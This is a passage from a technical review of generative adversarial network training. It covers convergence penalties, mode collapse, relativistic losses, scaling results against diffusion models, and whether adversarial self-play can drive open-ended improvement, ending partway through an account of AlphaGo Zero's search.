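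The penalty in the improved Wasserstein GAN pushes the size of the critic's gradient towards 1 instead of 0, so the critic keeps changing the generator even when the generator has matched the data.

### What the convergence proofs cover

A training method is locally convergent if it reaches the equilibrium whenever it starts close enough and takes small enough steps. Mescheder and colleagues proved that R1 and R2 give local convergence in general GANs, not only the Dirac-GAN, and compared the result with what was known about other methods.

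| Method | Converges locally if the data fill the space? | Converges locally if the data may lie on a thin surface? |
|---|---|---|
| Original GAN without a penalty | Yes | Not always |
| Wasserstein GAN, with clipping or with its gradient penalty | Not always | Not always |
| DRAGAN, another penalty that does not aim for a slope of zero | Yes | Not always |
| Instance noise | Yes | Yes |
| Consensus optimisation, which penalises the size of both players' gradients | Yes | Yes |
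| R1, R2 and Roth and colleagues' penalty | Yes | Yes |

The Wasserstein GAN fails to converge in the Dirac-GAN because the critic's best slope jumps from one limit to the opposite one when θ changes sign, and a critic that takes a fixed number of small steps cannot follow in time. This result applies only to such training, which is the usual kind. If the critic were always fully trained, the generator would reach the equilibrium. Consensus optimisation can create false resting points, where training stops even though the generator has not matched the data.

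Local convergence is a weak guarantee because it applies only when training starts close enough to the equilibrium. The theorem does not specify how close, and a new generator, which produces noise, starts far away. The proof also assumes that some setting of the generator's parameters reproduces the data distribution exactly, and that the discriminator can detect any small departure from it. Mescheder and colleagues left the effects of a finite dataset to future work.

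A method can still work without a convergence guarantee, and Mescheder and colleagues acknowledged that engineers had successfully used the Wasserstein GAN with its gradient penalty. When Mescheder's team tested five training methods on four simple two-dimensional datasets with six network designs, R1 and R2 did only slightly better than training with no penalty. The difference was larger for images. Training without a penalty quickly led to mode collapse, while training with R1 was stable on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on faces of 1024 by 1024 pixels.

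### Spectral normalisation and separate learning rates

Miyato and colleagues introduced another remedy, spectral normalisation, in 2018. It limits how steep the discriminator can be anywhere, whereas a gradient penalty pulls the slope towards zero at particular samples. Each layer of the discriminator multiplies its input by a matrix, and the matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch any input. Spectral normalisation rescales the matrices to keep this factor at or below 1. In the Dirac-GAN, a limit of 1 on the slope would keep ψ between −1 and 1, but training could still circle the equilibrium within that range.

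Limiting the discriminator's steepness still matters in new networks. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) trained an image generator against a discriminator built partly from a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Training collapsed without a limit on the discriminator's steepness. With spectral normalisation and two related limits, the generator produced better images than it did with the older type of discriminator.

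Giving the discriminator and generator separate learning rates, or step sizes, controls how fast they move relative to each other. Heusel and colleagues proposed this in 2017 so that the discriminator could keep up without taking several steps for each of the generator's. Their convergence proof assumes that the best discriminator changes smoothly as the generator changes. This assumption fails in the Dirac-GAN, which has no best discriminator unless θ is exactly 0, because a steeper slope always gives a better score. Mescheder and colleagues found that separate learning rates did not help there, and the equations show that unequal rates only stretch the circle into an ellipse.

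### Mode collapse

In mode collapse, the generator turns many different noise inputs into nearly the same image. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "the Helvetica scenario" in 2014 and warned that it happens when the generator trains too much without updates to the discriminator. The samples can still look sharp and realistic, so the sign of collapse is repetition.

Barnett (2018), in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, proved why a fixed discriminator leads to this result. The generator minimizes its part of the value function when every sample gets the highest score the discriminator gives to any image. Its best strategy is therefore to map all noise to the single highest-scoring image. Producing varied images doesn't improve the generator's result, because the discriminator scores each sample separately.

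But the discriminator keeps learning too. It learns to reject the image the generator keeps producing, and the generator switches to another. Barnett reproduces an illustration by Metz and colleagues in which the data form several separate clusters. The generator produces one cluster at a time and cycles between them as the discriminator learns to reject each one. As in the Dirac-GAN, the two networks keep responding to each other without making progress.

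Collapse can also halt training. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a generator of handwritten digits that produces only 8s, while the discriminator gives each one a score of 0.5. If a tenth of the real digits are 8s, an ideal discriminator would instead give each 8 a score of 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 0.09. So training stalls only if the discriminator has learned what an 8 looks like but not how common 8s are among real digits.

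### Comparing each fake with a real sample

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025; not the *R-Zero* team) attributes mode collapse to the classic loss, which only requires the discriminator to separate real samples from fakes. If a single boundary separates them all, the generator can improve its score by moving every fake to the same place just across that boundary. The paper cites a proof by Sun and colleagues that the classic loss has exponentially many bad local minima of this kind, meaning sets of samples that no small change can improve.

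They therefore use a relativistic, or paired, loss, which Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced in 2018. The discriminator gives each sample a score, and the loss depends only on the difference between the score of a real sample and that of a fake:

paired value = average of log[1 / (1 + e^(−(score of real − score of fake)))]

The discriminator raises the value of the paired loss by scoring real samples above the fakes paired with them, and the generator lowers it by closing the gap. The generator can no longer succeed just by moving its fakes across one shared boundary, because each fake is scored against a real sample. According to Huang and colleagues, this in effect keeps a boundary near every real sample. They report that Sun and colleagues proved the paired loss has no local minima in which the generator leaves out some kinds of sample.

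A small example shows the difference. Half of the real data are at point A and half at point B, and the generator produces two samples. If both samples are at A, the generator has collapsed, and one must move to B to match the data. The table gives the value of the game against the best possible discriminator at each stage of that move. The generator is trained to lower this value.

| Position of the two fakes | Classic loss | Paired loss, partners fixed | Paired loss, partners drawn at random |
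|---|---|---|---|
| Both at A | −0.95 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| One at A, one on the way to B | −0.69 | −0.35 | −0.17 |
| One at A, one at B | −1.39 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Under the classic loss, the travelling sample has to cross a hill, because it becomes easy to recognise as a fake as soon as it leaves A, and the value rises from −0.95 to −0.69. Gradient descent moves downhill, so the generator stays collapsed. With the paired loss and fixed partners, the hill becomes a plateau, because the sample at A already scores below its partner at B and leaving A does not raise the value.

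The last column is a reason for caution because, if every fake meets every real sample equally often, as in Huang and colleagues' formula, leaving A still raises the loss. Even a plateau would give gradient descent no slope to follow, and Huang and colleagues point out that a downhill path may exist without gradient descent finding it. The theory therefore makes it plausible that the paired loss reduces mode collapse, but the case for it depends on experiments.

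Pairing does not stop the players from circling. In the Dirac-GAN, the real sample's score is always zero, so subtracting it changes nothing and the players follow the same circle. Huang and colleagues proved that training with the paired loss does not always converge without a penalty, and that adding the R1 or R2 penalty makes it locally convergent.

Experiments also show that pairing alone is not enough to stabilize training. *Bridging GANs and Bayesian Neural Networks via Partial Stochasticity* (2025) tested relativistic GANs with an older network design and found them generally less stable than Wasserstein GANs. It measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which estimates how far generated images, as a group, are from real ones, so lower is better. On handwritten digits, the relativistic GANs had an average FID of 102 with a standard deviation of 184, so results varied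 greatly from run to run.

### R3GAN

In January 2025 Huang and colleagues combined the paired loss with R1 and R2 in a system called R3GAN. They first tested the parts separately on StackedMNIST, a dataset that combines three handwritten digits in each image. The dataset has 1,000 equally common kinds of image, from 000 to 999, so researchers can use a digit-recognition network to count how many kinds a generator produces.

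With R1 alone, training diverged early under both the classic and the paired loss. With R1 and R2 together, training was stable under both, but only the paired loss prevented mode collapse. The generator produced all 1,000 kinds with the paired loss and 693 with the classic loss. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the generator's distribution over the kinds to the true one was 0.08 for the paired loss and 0.93 for the classic loss.

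The failure of R1 alone shows that a local convergence guarantee may not be enough in practice. Mescheder and colleagues proved that the classic loss with R1 converges near the equilibrium, and Huang and colleagues proved the same for the paired loss. Yet training diverged with both losses, and varying the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 100 did not stabilise the paired version. Early in training, when the fakes are far from the real data, a powerful discriminator can be flat around the real examples, as R1 requires, but extremely steep around the fakes. In the failed runs, the discriminator's gradient on the fakes exploded. R2 prevents this by penalising the gradient there too.

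R1 alone had worked for Mescheder and colleagues on much harder images, and also for StyleGAN, Nvidia's well-known series of image generators. Its failure on StackedMNIST therefore shows that its success can depend on other details of the network, which is why GAN designs had accumulated so many special tricks. One of StyleGAN's tricks against mode collapse lets the discriminator measure how much the images in a batch differ. In an earlier test on StackedMNIST, this had raised the number of kinds covered only from 857 to 881.

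Huang and colleagues used their loss to rebuild StyleGAN2 without its special features. They tested each stage on FFHQ-256, a set of face photographs at 256 by 256 pixels, with short training runs and networks of similar size. StyleGAN2 scored an FID of 7.52. Removing the special features worsened this to 12.46, and the new loss improved it only to 11.65. Replacing the old networks with more modern designs brought it down to 7.05. Most of the recovery came from the networks, although Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss allowed them to change the networks freely.

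After full training with tuned settings, R3GAN beat StyleGAN2 on FFHQ-256, with an FID of 2.75 against 3.78 and a recall of 0.49 against 0.43. Recall estimates how much of the variety in the real data the generator covers, so even R3GAN missed a good deal of the variety in real faces. Covering 1,000 neatly separated combinations of digits is easier than covering all the ways faces differ. Huang and colleagues did not test the method on high-resolution ImageNet or on text-to-image generation.

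### Using the recipe elsewhere

Later systems have adopted R3GAN's loss, some with changes. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, combined the paired loss with approximations of R1 and R2 that take less computation. They add slight noise to an image and penalise the change in the discriminator's output, instead of calculating the gradient. Their larger networks still diverged when trained with the same settings as the smaller ones. A wider network changes its output more at each step, so they halved the learning rate for each doubling of width. *AgentGarten* (2026) uses the paired loss with exact penalties to compress a slow generator into a faster one. Most of its discriminator is frozen during training, which reduces the computation enough to make the exact penalties practical.

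The loss does not work equally well for every task. *When Does Adversarial Refinement Help?* (2026) reported a negative result after adapting the loss to fill gaps in time series, with added terms that reward closeness to the missing values and to the frequencies in the data.

Li and colleagues also found a slower failure. Their discriminator examines images through a frozen image-recognition network, whose outputs it mixes in random proportions. Engineers normally draw these proportions once and keep them throughout training. Image quality improved quickly at first, then began to fluctuate and slowly declined. The discriminator kept separating real from generated images by a large and nearly constant margin, so its scores did not reveal the decline. Randomly altering the training images, a standard remedy when a discriminator memorises its data, made little difference.

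Li and colleagues think that the generator and discriminator had adapted to one mixture, leaving errors that this mixture made hard to detect. When they gave a trained discriminator a new mixture, its margin fell from about 5 to about 0. This drop is weak evidence for their explanation, because a network trained on one encoding of its input would probably fail on any other. Better evidence comes from new, simple classifiers that they trained to tell real images from generated ones. The task was harder for these classifiers with the old mixture than with a new one, as one would expect if the generator had learned to make errors that the old mixture obscured. Drawing a new mixture every 5,000 steps prevented the decline.

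## Whether GANs reached a limit or were abandoned

Researchers disagree about why diffusion models displaced GANs as the leading image generators. If adversarial training stops producing better results as networks and datasets grow, it is a poor candidate for driving rapid self-improvement. But we can't infer much about what it can do from its decline if researchers simply stopped working on it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 are evidence against a scaling limit, at least on ImageNet, though they also confirm that larger GANs are harder to train. Engineers now use discriminators mainly in the final stage of training models that first learned by another method.

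### Two explanations for the decline

The usual explanation is that GANs are too unstable to scale. The researcher Tom Goldstein argued that training two opposed networks is inherently unstable, and that tricks reduce the problem but don't remove it. Three years passed between the first GAN and stable recipes for ImageNet. He thought it would have been extremely challenging to train a GAN on the much larger and more varied dataset behind DALL·E, OpenAI's text-to-image model. Dhariwal and Nichol gave a similar reason for working on diffusion. They said GANs tend to collapse without carefully chosen settings, which makes them hard to scale or apply to new kinds of data.

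The writer Gwern Branwen quotes and rejects two explanations for the decline of GANs, that they were unstable and that they scaled worse than diffusion models, in *GANs Didn't Fail, They Were Abandoned*, an essay from about late 2022. The evidence cited for instability was up to six years old, and some of it came from tiny images of handwritten digits. Nobody had published a scaling law for GANs, a formula for how quality improves with computation, so nobody could know that they scaled worse. Gwern argues that the few people interested in scaling GANs moved on or ran into trivial obstacles, while the people who later had the computing power preferred other methods.

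Gwern also asked researchers for examples of large GAN runs that had failed, and received none. Andrew Brock, who led the work on the largest GAN at the time, told Gwern that he had stopped because his interests changed, not because the model was having problems. Brock's answer is good evidence about that project, but the lack of reported failures is weaker evidence, because researchers seldom publish failed runs and few could afford to attempt one at this scale.

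### BigGAN as evidence for both sides

Brock's model was BigGAN, released in late 2018. In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2019) trained GANs on ImageNet at a larger scale than anyone before them. Raising the number of images per training step from 256 to 2,048 improved the FID from 18.65 to 12.39. Making the layers 50% wider in the finished design improved the FID from 10.48 to 8.51.

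The larger models also broke down sooner. The narrower version of the finished design collapsed after about 371,000 training steps, and the wider one after about 165,000. The R1 gradient penalty could prevent collapse, but at its recommended strength it cut the Inception Score, another measure of image quality, by 45%. Brock and colleagues got better results by letting training collapse and using a copy of the networks saved shortly before.

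Brock and colleagues suspected that the discriminator was memorising the training images, because its loss approached zero before the collapse. They tested it on photographs it had never seen. It classified more than 98% of the training images correctly but only 50–55% of the new ones, which is about as accurate as guessing. They did not regard this as a fault, since the discriminator's job is to give the generator a useful signal. But such a discriminator can't reliably tell whether images outside its training set are real. The forum post *GAN Discriminators Don’t Generalize?* argues that the 50–55% result is puzzling, because a discriminator that accepted only images it had memorised should have rejected nearly all the new photographs, not half of them.

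Brock and colleagues also trained BigGAN on 292 million photographs from JFT-300M, a Google dataset, compared with about 1.28 million in ImageNet. Training remained stable for hundreds of thousands of steps, and widening the network, which had not helped on ImageNet, improved the images. Gwern considers this the most exciting result in the paper because it suggests that instability comes from training small models on datasets small enough to memorise.

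The JFT-300M run was too short to show whether more data prevented collapse or only postponed it. One commenter on the forum post estimated that 500,000 steps would cover JFT-300M only about 3.4 times. By the same arithmetic, the wider ImageNet model had gone through its dataset about 260 times when it collapsed. Brock and colleagues did not report whether the discriminator also memorised JFT-300M.

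In 2020 Gwern took part in a partial replication by Tensorfork, an informal collaboration that pooled several datasets into about 110 million images and trained StyleGAN2 and BigGAN on them. Neither model diverged, but StyleGAN2 produced mostly "suggestive blobs", and BigGAN had a software bug and was far from finished when the experiment ended. The experiment showed that a GAN can get through the early part of training on a large, mixed dataset without diverging, but not that it can learn to reproduce such a dataset.

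### Tests from 2023 to 2026

GigaGAN, which Kang and colleagues published in 2023, came closer to the test Goldstein had in mind. It was a text-to-image GAN with about a billion parameters, trained on billions of captioned images. A version for ImageNet reached an FID of 3.45 after 480 passes through the training images. GigaGAN showed that a GAN could work at that scale. But Hyun and colleagues object that such projects tuned a single large model extensively for one task, which does not show how quality changes with size.

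Hyun's team therefore trained one GAN design at four sizes in 2025, with generators of 29 million to 602 million parameters. The generator and discriminator are both transformers. They work on a compressed representation of each image, which a separate, pretrained network converts to and from pixels. Two problems appeared. The first was that the generator's early layers did almost nothing, because the discriminator evaluated only the finished image and the last few layers alone could produce one that passed. Hyun's team fixed this by having the discriminator evaluate intermediate outputs as well, with more noise added to the earlier ones.

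The other problem was divergence, which led the team to lower the learning rate for wider networks. The second-smallest model had an FID of 15.6 at its own learning rate and 56.7 at the smallest model's rate, measured on 5,000 images.

With both fixes, the four sizes reached FIDs of 15.2, 9.5, 4.6 and 4.0 after 20 epochs. Hyun's team fitted a power law to the results:

FID ≈ 3.52 × 10⁵ · C^(−0.456)

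Here C is the total training computation in billions of arithmetic operations. Each doubling of C lowers the FID by about 27%. This is the kind of scaling law that Gwern had found missing, although it covers only one design and one fairly small dataset. The largest model reached an FID of 2.18 after 60 epochs, while DiT, a diffusion transformer of similar size, needed 1,400 epochs to reach 2.27. DiT takes 250 steps to produce an image. On the same graphics card, it took about 15 seconds per image, and the GAN took 0.08 seconds.

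Hyun's team trained the GAN's discriminator to imitate the internal features of DINOv2, an image-recognition network that others had trained on a large image collection. This improved the results substantially, and DiT had no such help. However, FID compares images using the features of a network trained on ImageNet, so a discriminator with similar features may lower the FID by more than the images improve. To check, Hyun's team repeated the measurement with features from CLIP, a network trained on captioned images. Their GAN still scored better than the other one-step generators they tested.

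Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Models*, trace instability to another cause. A GAN's loss specifies which images the generator should produce as a group, but not which noise should become which image. Infinitely many assignments are equally good, and the generator keeps drifting among them. Lin's team makes the noise *z* the same size as the image representation and adds a cost for moving far from it:

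transport cost = average of ‖G(z) − z‖² / n

where *n* is the number of values in the representation. In theory, exactly one of the generators that match the data has the lowest transport cost, which gives training a fixed target. The team has to reduce the weight of this cost as training proceeds, because otherwise it pulls the output back towards the noise. A constant weight gave an FID of 29.4 after 100 epochs, and a falling one gave 8.5.

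Their comparison without the transport cost is some of the best recent evidence for the usual account. The team trained a standard transformer with R3GAN's loss and penalties, which had stabilised another type of network. Training diverged at all three penalty strengths they tried, with FIDs above 170 after 20 epochs. Adding the transport cost brought the FID down to about 54 over the same period.

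With the transport cost, a 28-layer generator reached an FID of 2.38. Lin and colleagues then passed the signal through the same layers four times before producing an image, for an effective depth of 112 layers, and reached 1.94. They count this as one step, but it takes about as much computation as running the 28-layer version for four steps, which gave 2.02. Training all the layers together therefore helped only a little. The method also does not solve the vanishing gradient problem. When training stalled, the team manually tried earlier copies of the discriminator and continued from one that worked, so this GAN needed human intervention to keep improving.

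*Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026) reports the lowest one-step FID among these systems, 1.56 after 60 epochs. Its new model, CAT, uses a discriminator that judges intermediate images at several resolutions. The researchers noticed that the early images often showed a different scene from the final one, so they added a penalty for disagreement between them. CAT used the same learning rate at every model size and a discriminator of only 96 million parameters, even when the generator had 960 million. Its predecessor's trouble with larger networks therefore came at least partly from its design.

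The table compares these systems on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. Flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models, learn the direction in which to move from noise towards an image.

| System | Type | Steps per image | Epochs | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | GAN | 1 | Not given | 6.95 |
| GigaGAN | GAN | 1 | 480 | 3.45 |
| Adversarial flow model, 28 layers | GAN with transport cost | 1 | 125 | 2.38 |
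| Transformer GAN of 2025 | GAN | 1 | 60 | 2.18 |
| Adversarial flow model, 112 layers | GAN with transport cost | 1 | 120 | 1.94 |
| CAT | GAN | 1 | 60 | 1.56 |
| Improved MeanFlow | Flow model | 1 | 800 | 1.72 |
| SiT | Flow model | 250 | 1,400 | 2.06 |
| SiT with DINOv2 features | Flow model | 250 | 800 | 1.42 |

Epoch counts understate the computation used to train GANs, because each training step also trains a discriminator. Hyun and colleagues counted arithmetic operations instead and found that CAT still needed only about a seventeenth as much training computation as Improved MeanFlow. Models that generate images in many steps still produce better ones, and the best in their comparison had an FID of 1.13. These scores can't show whether a GAN can go beyond its data, because FID measures only how close generated images are to real photographs.

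### Discriminators as a finishing stage

Most discriminators in current image and video systems are applied to a model that has already learned to generate. They are used mainly in distillation, where a student network learns to produce in one or a few steps what a slow diffusion model produces in many. The student cannot copy the diffusion model's output exactly, and a loss that measures the error value by value tends to favour a slightly blurry compromise. A discriminator can easily identify blurry output as fake, so training against it restores sharp detail. According to Lin and colleagues, many of the best few-step generators rely on adversarial training for their final refinement.

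*AAD-1* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) explains why the discriminator comes last. The system generates video one piece at a time, with one step per piece. At the start of training, one-step output looks nothing like real video, and errors accumulate because each piece builds on the ones before it, so a discriminator can give little useful guidance. Training therefore has three stages, in which the student first imitates the teacher's denoising steps, then learns to match the teacher's distribution of clips, and only then trains against a discriminator that compares its clips with real ones. Combining the last two stages made training unstable, because the teacher's videos differ from real ones and the two losses pulled the student in different directions.

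Even after this preparation, the generator could exploit weaknesses in its discriminator. When the discriminator judged each frame using only the frames before it, the video tended to freeze on its opening image, since every frame still looked realistic. Li's team prevented this by having the discriminator give the whole clip a single score.

A discriminator can also improve a model without making it faster. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026), also from Lin's team, trained the finished SiT model for 10 more epochs against a discriminator that scored the direction in which SiT moved a partly noisy image. The FID fell from 8.26 to 3.63. Training for 10 more epochs with SiT's ordinary loss instead gave an FID of 8.64, so the extra training alone does not explain the gain.

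These figures are for images generated without guidance. Guidance is a common technique that pushes each image more strongly towards its label, which improves quality but changes the distribution the model produces. With guidance, the discriminator helped less, improving the figure from 2.06 to 1.53. A text-to-image model also improved modestly. Its score on GenEval, a test of whether images match their descriptions, rose from 0.81 to 0.85.

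Compute is another reason to add the discriminator late. In these experiments, the discriminator took 16 training steps for each step of the generator. Lin's team also trained a smaller model from scratch with the adversarial loss, and it improved more slowly per epoch than one trained with the ordinary loss. Both losses have the same ideal solution but differ in the errors a finite network makes when approximating it, so it takes less compute to do most of the training with the ordinary loss and then use the discriminator to correct the errors.

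### What survives of each account

Gwern was right that nobody had demonstrated a ceiling. On ImageNet, GANs have since improved steadily with more computation and caught up with other one-step generators. The claim that scale cures instability is much less secure. Larger datasets may help, but on a fixed dataset, larger networks collapsed sooner in 2018 and diverged in 2025 until Hyun's team adjusted the learning rate. The usual account was right that larger GANs are hard to train, but it wrongly treated that difficulty as proof of a limit.

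The difficulty of training GANs may also partly explain why researchers abandoned them. A diffusion model trains one network toward a fixed target, while a GAN has often needed new fixes for each size or type of network. Researchers could reasonably prefer the method that took less work, even if both would eventually have scaled.

A decisive comparison would train GANs and diffusion or flow models at several sizes on the same hundreds of millions of captioned images, for long enough that any late collapse would appear. Both sides would need the same type of network, the same compressed representation and equal access to pretrained features such as DINOv2, which alone lowered SiT's FID from 2.06 to 1.42. The computation counted for each side should include the discriminator and every failed or restarted run, and models should be compared at equal computation per image as well as at equal numbers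 of steps. Human ratings would help check the FID results.

There is still little evidence on captioned images. In a small test on MS-COCO, a set of captioned photographs, Hyun's transformer GAN scored an FID of 7.98 in one step, while the best diffusion model in the comparison scored 5.4 in 50 steps. The GAN was a first attempt with little tuning, and the two models were not matched for size or training computation.

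## The case that competition can drive self-improvement

The open-ended view holds that competition can make a learner better than anything in its data and keep improving it. This is a larger claim than that GANs could have kept pace with diffusion models at imitating photographs. The best evidence for it comes from board games, where programs that learned only by playing themselves became far stronger than any human. The argument mostly holds up in those games, but a program can improve enormously against its own copies and still lose to an opponent that amateurs beat.

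### The curriculum argument

In its strongest form, the case runs as follows:

1. An opponent that improves supplies tasks of the right difficulty, because it is never much too strong or much too weak for long.
2. The contest produces its own reward, so nobody has to label examples.
3. Each gain on one side puts pressure on the other, which must find an answer or keep losing.
4. Improvement can therefore continue without new data.

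Researchers use the term "curriculum" for a series of tasks that gets harder as the learner improves. The difficulty matters because a predictable result carries little information. If a player wins with probability *p*, the result of a game carries −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits. An even match carries 1 bit, while a match that the player loses 99 times in 100 carries only 0.08 bits. Beginners who play only grandmasters therefore learn very little from the results about which of their moves were better. A program that plays a copy of itself automatically gets an even match at every stage, from its first random moves onwards.

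Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give the current version of the argument for language models. They argue that as a model improves, new weaknesses appear and guide the creation of new tasks, and reliable evaluation turns the model's attempts into further training. Unlike the simple version of the argument, theirs requires that the tasks remain varied, solvable and relevant, and that there be a way to mark the answers. Otherwise the model, the source of its tasks and the evaluator may adapt to one another while results on independent tests stagnate or get worse.

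### Artificial curiosity

The idea is much older than GANs. By 1959, programs were learning by playing games against themselves. In 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an agent that would learn from a contest between two neural networks, with no game to win and no teacher. In *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, Schmidhuber (2019) reviews this work and claims priority for it.

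In artificial curiosity, one network, the controller, chooses actions, and another, the world model, predicts their effects. The world model learns to reduce its prediction errors, while the controller is rewarded for those same errors. The controller therefore looks for situations that the model cannot yet predict. Once the model has learned to predict them, they no longer produce a reward, and the controller has to find new ones. This is a simple version of the curriculum argument in which the reward comes from prediction errors instead of from winning.

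A well-known flaw in the scheme is that the controller can collect reward forever by watching a television that shows random noise, because the noise never becomes predictable. In 1991 Schmidhuber changed the reward from the model's error to the reduction in that error. The controller then gets a reward of 0.2 if the error on an experiment falls from 0.5 to 0.3, but nothing for watching the noise if the error there stays at 0.5.

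He also introduced predictability minimization that year. An encoder network turns an image into a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and a predictor network predicts each number from the others. The encoder learns to make these predictions fail. Ideally, each number describes something about the image that cannot be predicted from the other numbers.

Schmidhuber derives the GAN as a restricted form of artificial curiosity. The controller receives only random noise and takes only one action, outputting an image. In a fixed share of cases, a real image from the training set replaces the controller's image. The environment then returns 1 if the image belongs to the training set and 0 otherwise, and the world model tries to predict which. The controller is now a generator and the world model a discriminator. With a logarithmic prediction error, this is the original GAN's zero-sum game, though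 engineers actually use an alternative loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues had discussed predictability minimization in 2014 and rejected the comparison. In the passages that Schmidhuber quotes, they called it "only a regularizer", an extra term that keeps a network's internal values statistically independent while the network learns some other task. In a GAN, by contrast, the competition is the only training criterion. They also denied that predictability minimization was a minimax game, in which one player minimises what the other maximises. Schmidhuber answers that, in papers from the 1990s, his group trained the two networks on images to push the same quantity in opposite directions, with no other task.

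The equations Schmidhuber cites support him on that point. But he acknowledges that, to his knowledge, no paper on predictability minimization mentioned using it to generate new data, the use that made GANs famous. He had the principle of two networks with opposed goals by 1990, and researchers in Montréal later showed that it could produce pictures.

How Schmidhuber gets from artificial curiosity to GANs matters more for the claim about self-improvement than who was first. He gets there by adding restrictions, each of which removes something that kept the curious agent learning. The original controller could act many times in a row, choose where to look and invent its own experiments. The generator's environment only indicates whether an image is in a given set. Schmidhuber describes GANs as "more" supervised than other uses of his idea. If GANs are a special case of artificial curiosity,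 they are one of the least promising cases for open-ended improvement.

Schmidhuber argues that the noisy television is not a problem for GANs, because every image either is or is not in the training set. That is true of a finite set, but in the idealised game of the 2014 proof, a perfect generator leaves the discriminator guessing at random. A controller rewarded for its model's improvement would get no reward there and would learn to do something else, whereas a generator has no other task to switch to.

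In 1997, Schmidhuber moved to a design less like a GAN, in which two halves of one agent jointly propose small programs and bet on their results. If the halves disagree, the agent runs the program, and the half that was wrong loses reward to the other. Each half therefore gains by finding programs whose results the other mispredicts. But the program's output settles the bet, so neither half can win by persuasion alone.

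### Open-endedness and experience

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define what it would mean for such a process to continue. They imagine an observer who watches a system produce a series of artefacts, such as inventions or successive versions of a program, and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artefact number T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

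- **Novelty:** for every t and every later T, some still later artefact T′ is harder to predict, so E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability:** seeing more of the series always helps, so E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

A television showing random noise fails the novelty condition, because the observer soon knows as much about the noise as anyone can. One that keeps jumping to arbitrary new channels fails the learnability condition, because watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next. AlphaGo's successive versions satisfy both conditions. Professional players were surprised by AlphaGo's moves and improved their results against it by studying them, but later versions could beat players who had studied the earlier ones.

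From this definition, Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms every human at a wide range of tasks, must be open-ended. Human societies gain knowledge by continually inventing things, and a system that only absorbs a fixed stock of human data, however large, cannot do the same. A superhuman system would have to create and test its own knowledge.

This makes open-endedness a requirement for superhuman AI but does not show that competition can meet it. The definition requires only that the artefacts remain surprising and learnable, not that they get better at anything, and what counts as interesting depends on how the observer measures error. Hughes and colleagues expect the system to learn "in interaction with a source of evidence" rather than in a closed contest, and they point out that self-play of AlphaGo's kind cannot by itself discover new science.

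Hughes and colleagues also describe AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible tasks. The training procedure favoured the tasks from which AdA could learn most, but the novelty of its abilities began to level off after about a month. They attribute this to the limited variety of the tasks and the limited size of the network, so even an automatic curriculum depends on the variety of tasks available.

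David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made the most prominent recent version of the argument. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that a new generation of agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from experience, meaning the results of their own actions. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*, they expect the amount of this experience to far exceed the human data used to train today's models.

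Both have since founded companies on this idea. Silver's is Ineffable Intelligence in London, whose aim The Decoder quotes as an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. It has also hired three of Silver's colleagues from AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that mastered the video game StarCraft II. The funding shows that investors are confident, but it is not evidence that the method works outside games.

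Sutton's position since then is harder to reconcile with the curriculum argument. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab, and Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* presents their view that training on synthetic data is "a big mistake". They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations by acting in the world. Self-play in a simulated game also produces synthetic data, so by Sutton's reasoning it could make an agent excellent at the game without teaching it much about anything else. Premise 4 would then hold only inside the simulator.

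### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

The strongest evidence for the argument is AlphaGo Zero. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave it the rules of Go but no human games. A single neural network took in the current and recent positions of the black and white stones and produced a probability, *p*, for each possible move and an estimate, *v*, of who would win. Both outputs were useless at first, and the program played at random.

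A player that only imitated its own moves would never improve, so AlphaGo Zero used Monte Carlo tree search to find better moves than its network's own. Before each move, the program explored 1,600 possible continuations, which took about 0.4 seconds. At each step of a continuation, it followed the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average of the network's estimates for the positions that earlier continuations reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the probability the network initially assigned to the move and N is how often the search has already tried it.

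The search therefore begins with the moves to which the network gives the highest probabilities. As N grows, the bonus shrinks, and the results of looking further ahead count for more. A move that looked good at first but leads to bad positions gets a low Q, so the program stops exploring it. When the search ends, its own probabilities, π, are the shares of continuations that went through each move.

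The numbers in this example are invented:

| Move | Network's probability, *p* | Continuations explored | Search's probability, *π* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 400 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 1,120 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.10 | 80 | 0.05 |

The network preferred A, but looking ahead showed that B was better. Training then adjusts the network so that its immediate guess comes closer to 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The next search starts from this improved guess, wastes less effort on A and can look further along B, which produces a better target again. The loss combines this with a lesson from the result of the game:

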